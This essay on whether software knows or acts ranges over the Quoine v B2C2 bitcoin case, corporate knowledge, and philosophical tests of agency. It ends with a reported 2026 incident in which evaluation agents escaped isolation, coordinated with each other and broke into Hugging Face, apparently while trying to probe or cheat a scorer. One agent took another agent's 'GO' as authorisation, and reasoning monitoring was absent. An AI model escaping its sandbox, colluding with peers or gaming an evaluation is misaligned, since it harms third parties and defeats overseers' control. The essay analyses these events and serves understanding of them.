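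The trial judge, Simon Thorley, said that the programs had "no mind of their own". He compared them to a robot that assembles cars and to a kitchen blender. To find the intention behind what a blender does, a court asks about the cook who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. For a trading program, Thorley thought the right person was the programmer, who made it work as it did. He therefore asked what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. He found that Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had not believed that only a mistaken buyer would ever pay 10 bitcoin, so the defence failed.

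Four of the five appeal judges agreed. Critics had complained that the trial judgment expected a programmer to predict the future, but the majority replied that he needn't foresee the particular mistake. It would be enough if he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of this. The judges in the majority also counted anything the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the sale. If B2C2 had discovered Quoine's fault on 18 April and left its program on to profit from it, Boonen's innocence in 2016 would not have helped the company.

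The majority had another reason for rejecting the defence at common law. They thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance objected that the majority were judging a sale by what one man had thought ten months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the sale would have thought. Such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 did within hours. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he didn't think people who use them agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction. He would have let the court undo the sale, unless doing so harmed someone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith.

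The majority thought it artificial to imagine a trader examining a sale when both sides had agreed to trade without human review. This objection has some force, because a seller who honestly fails to notice the other side's mistake, and learns of it the next day, can normally keep the benefit of the deal. Lord Mance's test treats B2C2 as if it had known at 11.52 pm something it learned only in the morning. His best answer is that a person making the same sale would have seen the mistake at once, and a company shouldn't be better off because it replaced that person with a program.

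That is a good reason to return the bitcoin, but it doesn't show that anyone knew about the mistake. The judges all accepted that neither the program nor anyone at B2C2 knew at the time, but they disagreed about what should follow.

### Whether determinism matters

Both courts stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic (Thorley said "largely deterministic"), meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. But this can't be why it knew nothing. If Boonen had made the program add a small random amount to each price, it would no longer have been deterministic, but it would have known no more than before. A language model that always picks the most probable next word is also deterministic, at least in principle, and it would be odd if changing that setting could make it know where Koraku-en is. People may be deterministic too, but a court can decide whether the printer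 buyers knew about the mistake without settling that question.

The Singapore Court of Appeal conflated determinism with the inability to develop new responses. That inability matters to the argument because it is why the price of 10 bitcoin traces back to a choice Boonen made. It gives the court a reason to ask what Boonen knew, but it doesn't prove that the program knew nothing.

There is better evidence of that among the technical details of the trial. To avoid selling too much ether at once, the program valued one ether at 50 dollars. To avoid placing orders too small to matter, it valued one bitcoin at 1,200 dollars. Together, these figures imply a price of

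50 / 1,200 ≈ 0.042 bitcoin for one ether

This is very close to the market rate, so the program contained enough information to show that 10 bitcoin was about 240 times too much. But it never compared the price of an order with these figures. A human trader who had both figures in mind and still asked for 10 bitcoin could hardly claim that she did not know the price was abnormal. In the program, each figure did one job and was cut off from the rest, like the rules of grammar that Stich refused to call beliefs. A program that combined them would have been just as deterministic, but a better candidate for knowing that something was wrong.

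### When no programmer foresaw it

Suppose a company uses a trained network to trade, and its developers reward the network for making a profit. When a market suddenly empties during training, somebody will often pay a hundred times the usual price, and these buyers are all victims of some technical fault. The network learns to detect the signs of a fault and raise its prices in response, though nobody at the company has thought of this.

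The majority's rule gives a bad result here. No programmer knew or intended anything about mistaken buyers, so the company would apparently keep the money, even though its network, unlike Boonen's program, had learned to exploit mistakes. The appeal judges avoided saying this by limiting their rule to deterministic programs. Thorley also left open what should happen with a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". But the network might be deterministic once its training was over, and the difficulty would remain, because nobody chose what it does.

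Courts could deal with some of these cases under existing law, because they treat wilful blindness as actual knowledge. A company would lose if it suspected what its network was doing and deliberately avoided finding out. If it had never thought about it, it would probably win, unless the court decided that it ought to have known and had behaved unconscionably.

A court could also have someone look inside the network, as researchers have done with language models. They might find a state that indicates that a buyer is mistaken and causes the network to raise its price. The company would then be making money from information about other people's mistakes, even if none of its employees had that information. This would be a strong reason to make the company return the money, whether or not the network's state counts as knowledge. Lord Mance's test would probably give the same result without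 examining the network, which is an advantage because such examinations often fail.

### How a company knows things

Courts already attribute knowledge to companies, which have no brains. Thorley quoted the British judge Lord Briggs as saying that courts are used to identifying the governing mind of a corporation and will no doubt be able to do the same for robots. B2C2 is a company, so what Boonen knew mattered only because the judges counted it as B2C2's knowledge.

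The leading case on whose knowledge counts is *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission*, which the Privy Council in London decided in 1995 on appeal from New Zealand. Meridian's chief investment officer had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company with money that Meridian managed. Anyone with such a stake had to disclose it as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian's directors didn't know about the purchase, but the Privy Council held that Meridian knew because the investment officer did.

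Lord Hoffmann explained that a court has to ask, for each rule, whose knowledge is meant to count as the company's. The purpose of this rule was prompt disclosure. If only the directors' knowledge had counted, companies would have had a reason to let their directors pay as little attention as possible to their investment managers. Similarly, a rule that counts only what programmers know gives companies a reason not to examine what their trading networks have learned.

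Lord Hoffmann also denied that the company itself exists apart from the rules. On his view, "Meridian knew" means that somebody knew and that the rules attribute this knowledge to Meridian. Calling this attribution a fiction seems too strong. A rugby referee who awards a penalty try is applying a rule about what counts as a try, not pretending that a player carried the ball over the line.

The word "fiction" better describes what an American appeal court allowed in *United States v. Bank of New England* in 1987. The court approved an instruction that let the jury add together what different employees of the bank knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. If courts applied the same rule to the parts of B2C2's program, its two dollar figures would together count as knowledge of the market rate. That seems wrong, because the program lacked any connection between the two figures.

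### List and Pettit on groups

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group, such as a company, can be an agent in its own right. They hold that an agent needs something like beliefs and desires, and the ability to act on them. Their opening example of an agent is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

A voting problem illustrates how a group's views can differ from its members' views. Suppose a company's three directors must decide whether an offer is a mistake. All three agree that it is a mistake if and only if the price is abnormal and no news explains it.

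| | Is the price abnormal? | Is there no news to explain it? | Is the offer a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. For connected questions like these, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent and complete answers for every combination of consistent views the members might hold. The directors might therefore vote only on the first two questions and let those answers settle the third. The company's official view would then be that the offer is a mistake, although two of its three directors disagree.

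This shows that we can't always find out a company's view by counting how many of its members hold it. The company may still not believe anything, since a spreadsheet could work out the third answer from the votes. List and Pettit can reply that the company also acts on its view, for example by refusing to trade, and keeps it consistent with its other views. This reply is plausible if we accept the intentional stance or something close to it, but it applies to programs as well as companies. Part of B2C2's program adjusted prices to keep B2C2's holdings near a target, so it may have been a very simple agent by List and Pettit's definition. But it had no state that represented anybody as mistaken.

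List and Pettit may be right that companies with real procedures for reaching decisions are agents, but the decision in Meridian doesn't depend on that. If a company's only director is also its only employee, the company knows what she knows, and there is no group to be an agent. A gang of burglars may be organised enough to be an agent by List and Pettit's definition without being a legal person. So a court's finding that a company knew something doesn't show that there was a knower besides the people in it.

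### Proposals for reform

In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, concluded that existing law was adequate for contracts written partly or wholly in code. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting. Under one provision, a party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew this or could reasonably be expected to have known it. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 10 bitcoin for one ether. But to determine whether B2C2 could be expected to know this, a court would still have to decide whose knowledge counts and at what time.

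The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is more cautious about systems that act autonomously and adapt. It includes a section on the "mental element", the state of mind that many legal rules require. The law firm Wiggin quotes the paper's warning about "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) notes that the Commission's paper proposes no reforms but traces many of the difficulties to AI systems' lack of legal personality.

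According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission expects people to consider legal personality for AI more often, but isn't convinced that any current system is advanced enough. Companies don't have to meet a similar standard, since even a company with no staff becomes a legal person once it is registered. One could defend this difference by arguing that a company has people whose knowledge a court can attribute to it. If a trading program became a legal person, Quoine might be able to sue it, but the court would still need a rule for which of the program's internal states counted as its knowledge.

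## The AI agent: whether it acts or is only used

B2C2's program offered ether at 10 bitcoin because Boonen had typed in that figure. With an AI agent, nobody specifies the steps in advance. A traveller might ask one to get him from Tokyo to Koraku-en by noon and leave it to find a train, book a seat and deal with whatever goes wrong.

Such an agent consists of a language model, the text the model currently has to work with (its context), and some tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), which discusses AI agents for research in cosmology, writes the choice of a step as

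aₜ ~ π(· | G, T, Cₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is step number t, G is the goal, T is the set of tools, and Cₜ₋₁ is the context just before the step. The policy, π, gives every possible step a probability, and ~ means that the system draws its step according to those probabilities. If the model writes a request for the timetable, an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes its next request. If the result shows that the 7.30 train is full, a request for a later train becomes more likely. The cycle continues until the model writes that it has finished or its budget runs out.

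Calling an AI system an agent doesn't show that it acts, because the word has several meanings. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one in 1995. On the weak notion, an agent works by itself, responds to its surroundings, takes the initiative and deals with other agents. The stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. In law, an agent acts on another person's behalf, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a legal agent agrees to be under that person's control, which software doesn't do.

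The fact that people use AI agents for their own purposes also doesn't settle whether the agents act. A customs officer uses a sniffer dog, but the dog still searches the suitcase. The traveller uses his booking agent, and the question is whether he *only* uses it, as he uses his umbrella.

### What the system would have done otherwise

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent under this definition, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same and let water past. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

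Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are therefore

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

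going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose somebody makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Going left now gives it the 0.70 chance. A mouse that finds this out and starts going left is an agent, but a clockwork mouse that always goes right is not, even though it did just as well on the original ice.

A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. But if its designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever earns a reward, the same way. They count the whole training process as an agent because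 it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally doesn't count, because it no longer changes.

Including the design process seems too generous. A spade's maker would have given it a different blade if the soil had been different, yet nobody thinks the spade and its maker together form another agent in addition to the maker. Kenton and colleagues can reply that they want to find where a system's goal-directedness comes from, and in the spade's case all of it comes from the maker. This reply is reasonable, but it means the larger system can pass the test without settling whether the thing in front of us acts.

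An AI agent is harder to place than a thermostat. Suppose a fault in the railway's website makes it cancel a seat whenever anyone asks to reserve one. A capable agent will read the cancellation notice and try another way of booking. In one sense its policy hasn't changed, because π is the same function as before with a different context, but it would be unfair to disqualify the agent for that. A woman who slips on ice and then walks more carefully has also received new information, and the way her brain learns may be the same as before. The test is meant to exclude things like the rock and the clockwork mouse, which carry on regardless of what their behaviour achieves, whereas the booking agent changes what it does when a booking fails.

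### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. One can explain a system as a device, by saying which output follows which input, or as an agent, by saying what it is trying to achieve. They give the two kinds of explanation equal odds at the start and then compare how well each predicts what the system did:

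P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour under the goal-based explanations taken together, and M_device is its probability under the input-output explanations taken together. If M_agent is 0.002 and M_device is 0.0001, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0001), or about 95%.

The test used a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be treated as a device, which chooses each move based only on its last move and the square in front of it, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons and occasionally makes mistakes. The method can also allow for a triangle that switches goals partway, since people do that too.

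A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it falls in a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because the rule "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room at this temperature". The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves counts as an agent, even without any search ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

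Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a rock that reaches a goal by luck for an agent. Similarly, a clockwork mouse crossing ice can look just like a real one until someone changes the ice and only the real mouse adapts. Orseau and colleagues could answer that an observer should watch for longer and in more varied conditions, as experimenters already do.

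The method also can't show whose agency it has detected. If a railway clerk were secretly typing the booking agent's requests, the goal-based explanation would predict them just as well, but the clerk would be booking the seat. The boy with the strings raises the same problem. Orseau and colleagues assume that we have already identified the system and describe their result as relative to the observer, so they aren't claiming to settle where the behaviour comes from.

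To tell whether an AI agent acts or is only used, we have to look at causes. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose three criteria for minimal agency that are meant to be open to inspection. The action must be grounded in beliefs and desires, it must be coherent given the system's model of the world, and its causes must be traceable. These criteria exclude a puppet, but they are strict for a minimal notion of agency. A network that learned New York taxi routes without a proper map of the city might fail the second, and so might many insects.

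### Whether it depends on how we look

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that any such test could give one right answer. They start from the account of agency that Barandiaran and colleagues gave and divide it into four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that somebody has to make a choice before we can check any of these:

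1. *Boundary.* A man feeling his way with a stick could include the stick or not. The boundary of an AI agent could take in the model alone, or the model with its instructions and tools.
2. *Source.* Whether a causal test finds an agent depends on which variables the tester puts into the model, as Kenton and colleagues themselves acknowledge.
3. *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Some further principle has to tell us which goals are meaningful.
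4. *Adjustment.* A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of policy counts.

The fourth point explains why it was hard to say whether the booking agent had adapted. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, and that doesn't follow. We choose where to draw the line between hills and mountains, but Everest is a mountain wherever we sensibly draw it. Similarly, a cheetah may be an agent and a rock a non-agent in every frame worth using. Abel and colleagues can reply that somebody must first say which frames are worth using. They leave that question open, and they say they haven't yet formally proved their claim.

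The boundary of a bacterium is also less a matter of choice than they suggest, because the cell makes its own membrane. Engineers decide what belongs to an AI agent, and they can change their minds later. So agency may depend on the frame more in machines than in living things.

### Acting for a reward and acting for a reason

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it was trained. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers, as when it labels photographs. Systems trained either way satisfy Dretske's requirements for agency, because they have learned which output to give for which input. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's later benefits. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning may give up a bishop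 now to win the game in ten moves, whereas a system that labels photographs gains nothing later by getting a label wrong now.

By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent. If developers then reward it for completing long tasks, it can learn that looking up a timetable is worthwhile for what it makes possible, even though nobody rewards the lookup itself. On this view, the model becomes an agent by learning what its tools are for, not just by having them.

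Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that we may reasonably describe some systems as acting for reasons. These systems use a model of their environment to work out what each possible step would lead to before choosing one. In Butlin's view, they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals.

Leonard Dung disagrees in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. He accepts that forward search is a sophisticated way of pursuing goals, but says a reason for acting must be a reason *for the system*. When a woman reaches for her cup, her brain may compare several paths for her hand, but the facts it compares are not her reasons for taking one path. Dung suggests that a system could act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them as reasons. *Two kinds of purposive action* similarly holds that people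 who act for reasons know they could explain themselves if they had to.

Butlin has a good reply. The comparison of paths doesn't give the woman's reasons because there is much more to her than her motor system, and she has other reasons for reaching, such as thirst. A chess program may have nothing besides the search to which the reasons could belong. If reflecting on one's reasons were necessary for having any, a dog that runs round a fence to get its ball would have no reason for going round. Dung leaves open whether there are simpler ways of owning a reason, and if there are, someone has to explain why forward search isn't one of them.

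Many AI agents write out their reasoning before each step, and sometimes compare what different steps would lead to. This reasoning doesn't prove how the system chose, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of adding that it hadn't used. But Claude gave that description after doing the sum, whereas reasoning written before a step is part of the context for that step and can at least influence it.

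Dung describes agency with five dimensions, rather than as one property that a thing has or lacks. He says that language models without augmentation lack autonomy and efficacy. The last column of this table applies his account to an agent with tools.

| Dimension | What it measures | Chatbot without tools | AI agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in spite of disturbances | Some | Some, often more |
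| Autonomy | Starting by itself, and learning rather than relying on what the designer built in | Waits for a prompt | Somebody starts it, but it may run for days |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | Only produces text | As far as its tools reach |
| Planning | Taking steps for the sake of later ones | Limited | Considerable after training on long tasks |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Disputed | Disputed |

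Dung holds that an agent must have at least minimal goal-directedness. His test for that comes from Dennett, so a thermostat that keeps a room warm when somebody opens a window seems to pass. He can accept this because the thermostat scores close to nothing on every other dimension. A more serious problem is that the profile doesn't establish which dimensions matter. A general who fights a war entirely through orders scores badly on efficacy, because other people do all the fighting, but he is certainly acting. Different dimensions probably matter for different purposes. Efficacy and planning matter to someone worried about what a system might do, while intentionality matters to someone deciding whether to blame it.

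### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi thinks we can settle the matter of agency without crediting AI with any mind at all. In 2004 he and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent is a system that

1. interacts with its surroundings, so that each can affect the other;
2. can change its state without an outside stimulus;
3. can change the rules by which it changes state, as a result of experience.

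They added that a system meets these conditions only relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. This idea anticipated Abel and colleagues by two decades. Since 2023 Floridi has described language models as agency without intelligence. They get results, just as a dishwasher cleans plates without washing them the way a person does or understanding anything about dirt.

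Floridi's comparison with a dishwasher is weak. A dishwasher works because engineers built a closed space where the water, the racks and the heat are always in the same place. An AI agent booking a trip may find that the train is full, that the website has changed or that the traveller forgot to mention his bicycle. The more varied the obstacles it overcomes, the less informative it is to say that no intelligence is involved. Floridi can reply that by intelligence he means understanding, and that success never proves understanding. That is true, but he then needs evidence that AI agents lack understanding, and the dishwasher comparison doesn't provide it.

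Others argue that language models are not agents because they are not alive. In 2024 Barandiaran and Almendros applied the criteria of minimal agency to ChatGPT. They argued that it doesn't produce itself, that it has no norms of its own, and that it is only partly the source of its interactions, since it waits for somebody to write to it. The third point is weaker for models that use tools and carry out long tasks, but the first two are unaffected. Steward's requirement that an agent have a body would also exclude most AI agents. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) keeps her idea that things are *up to* an agent but stresses that a changing framework of factors always limits what can be up to it, which makes it easier for software to count as an agent.

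Giving a system needs does not seem to change whether it acts, which is a problem for anyone who thinks action requires life or needs. Imagine two copies of the booking agent. One has to pay for its own computers out of its commissions, and its owner will delete it if it runs out of money. The other is under no such threat. They book the same seats by the same steps, and it would be odd if only the first one booked anything. A defender of the requirement can say that paying a bill is not like metabolism, because the program loses nothing by being deleted. This may well be right, but it suggests that needs determine whether things can go badly *for* a system, not whether it does anything.

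### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI ran large numbers of agents on an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents found ways to communicate and get online, and several hundred broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

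In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and repeated OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation problem. Between late July and mid-August, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 700 agents had taken part. According to the report, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

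The report by Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI's report both came out on 26 August, and they differ slightly about the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a main cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Both reports say that the agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

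What happened is hard to explain without mentioning this false belief, or something very like it. A list of the agents' inputs and outputs would be impractically long, while "they want to pass and think the scorer is checking" predicts what they would look for next. The AI systems count as agents by the standard of Orseau and colleagues, and probably by Butlin's too, since OpenAI had trained its models by reinforcement learning.

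Applying Kenton's test would mean telling some agents that the scorer accepts any right answer, then seeing whether they submit one and stop. Neither report describes such an experiment, and Wijk and colleagues could not question the model mainly responsible. OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This shows that instructions and software strongly affect what the agents do, but not that the agents would have acted differently if their actions had different effects.

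The same finding raises Abel's problem about boundaries. If the agent is the model alone, then one agent behaved very differently in two settings, as a person may at work and on holiday. If the agent includes its instructions, there were two agents. Some agents also refused to take part, and one wrote that the intrusion was "clearly unethical". One internal model drove most of the attack. If the agent that refused was running on that model, counting the model as the agent would mean that it both refused and joined in. It makes more sense to count each run as a separate agent, because each had its own task and context.

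The refusals also look like what Dung requires for acting on reasons, since these agents considered a reason for joining and rejected it. But in a less impressive case, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. This may show that the first agent's scruples had little influence on what it did. It doesn't show that the agent had no reasons, since people also abandon their scruples when somebody gives them an order.

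The evidence about motives has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. The agents' written reasoning may also not accurately reflect what motivated them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* put the word "motives" in quotation marks when it reported METR's call for research into what drives such behaviour. That caution is reasonable, but METR also wants to know how the motives arose from training, and that question would be pointless if "motives" were only a figure of speech.

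### Whether "the agents did it" is literally true

In the widest sense of "do", the agents did it, because they changed things on Hugging Face's computers, as acid changes zinc. But anyone who says the agents "did" the intrusion also means at least that no person was choosing the steps, that the steps depended on what they were likely to achieve, and that something in the agents represented the aim and the situation and caused the steps.

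The first seems to be true. OpenAI describes the events as dangerous actions "that no human directed", and nothing in the outside investigation contradicts this. The second is very likely, because the agents kept changing their approach as results came in.

The third is plausible, but researchers could test it more directly. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it gave the capital of California. Researchers could look for a state in these agents that represents the scorer as checking their methods, and switch it off. If the agents then handed in their answers, the false belief would explain what they had done before, much as a burglar's belief about an alarm explains why he cuts a wire. If nothing changed, what they said about the scorer might have had little to do with their behaviour. They would still have done something,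 but the August reports would be wrong about their motives.

None of this requires the agents to be conscious, unless having beliefs and desires requires consciousness. Dung sets consciousness aside and says it is an open question whether full agency is possible without it. For now, "the agents did it" is probably true in the sense that a dog digs up a flower bed. To say they did it in the sense that a burglar breaks into a house, we would also need to know that they could understand the reasons against it and be guided by them. The refusals are some evidence that they could, and the episode with the deadline is some evidence that they couldn't.

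### Whether that would excuse the company

Even if the agents did it, OpenAI isn't necessarily less responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide between them. When a man pays a thief to steal a painting, the thief's guilt doesn't reduce his. Someone who wanted no crime can also be responsible for failing to prevent one.

In 1970 the House of Lords heard a case about seven young offenders who had escaped at night from a working party on an island in Poole Harbour and damaged a yacht. The officers in charge had allegedly gone to bed. Nobody doubted that the boys were agents and had acted against the officers' wishes. The judges held that the Home Office could still owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, because the officers had control of the boys and this sort of damage was what one would expect if they escaped. The decision concerned what the officers themselves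 had failed to do, and did not apply the rule about whose knowledge counts as a company's.

OpenAI was in a similar position, and by its own account it had warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring of written reasoning that it was already using elsewhere. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Training may have made things worse by rewarding similar cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*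 reports that the company concluded it had failed at alignment, meaning what its models were disposed to do, as much as at security.

None of these facts depends on whether the agents acted. OpenAI was careless with dangerous tools if the agents were only tools, and it failed to supervise them if they did act. The company would have a better excuse if nobody could have foreseen the intrusion, but that excuse would be equally good in either case.

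The agents might also be responsible. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls an agent morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. At least one person thinks praise is appropriate. In a LessWrong comment on the METR report, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the names of the agents that had refused, so that people could honour and remember them. Blame is harder to make sense of because the agents lack needs. Most of the runs ended within days, and there is no good evidence that ending them, or retraining the model, was bad for anything.

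Floridi and Sanders would call an artificial agent accountable, but not responsible, for harm if it was the source of that harm. They thought the fitting response was to modify, isolate or delete the agent. OpenAI did something close to this when it quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the attack. But people also quarantine contaminated batches of medicine, so quarantining a model doesn't imply that it acted.

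If the agents did act, OpenAI's duties would be heavier, if anything. An owner who leaves a clever dog in the garden has to consider that it may find its own way out, which is not a concern with a lawnmower in a locked shed. After the intrusion, OpenAI extended its monitoring of written reasoning to all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
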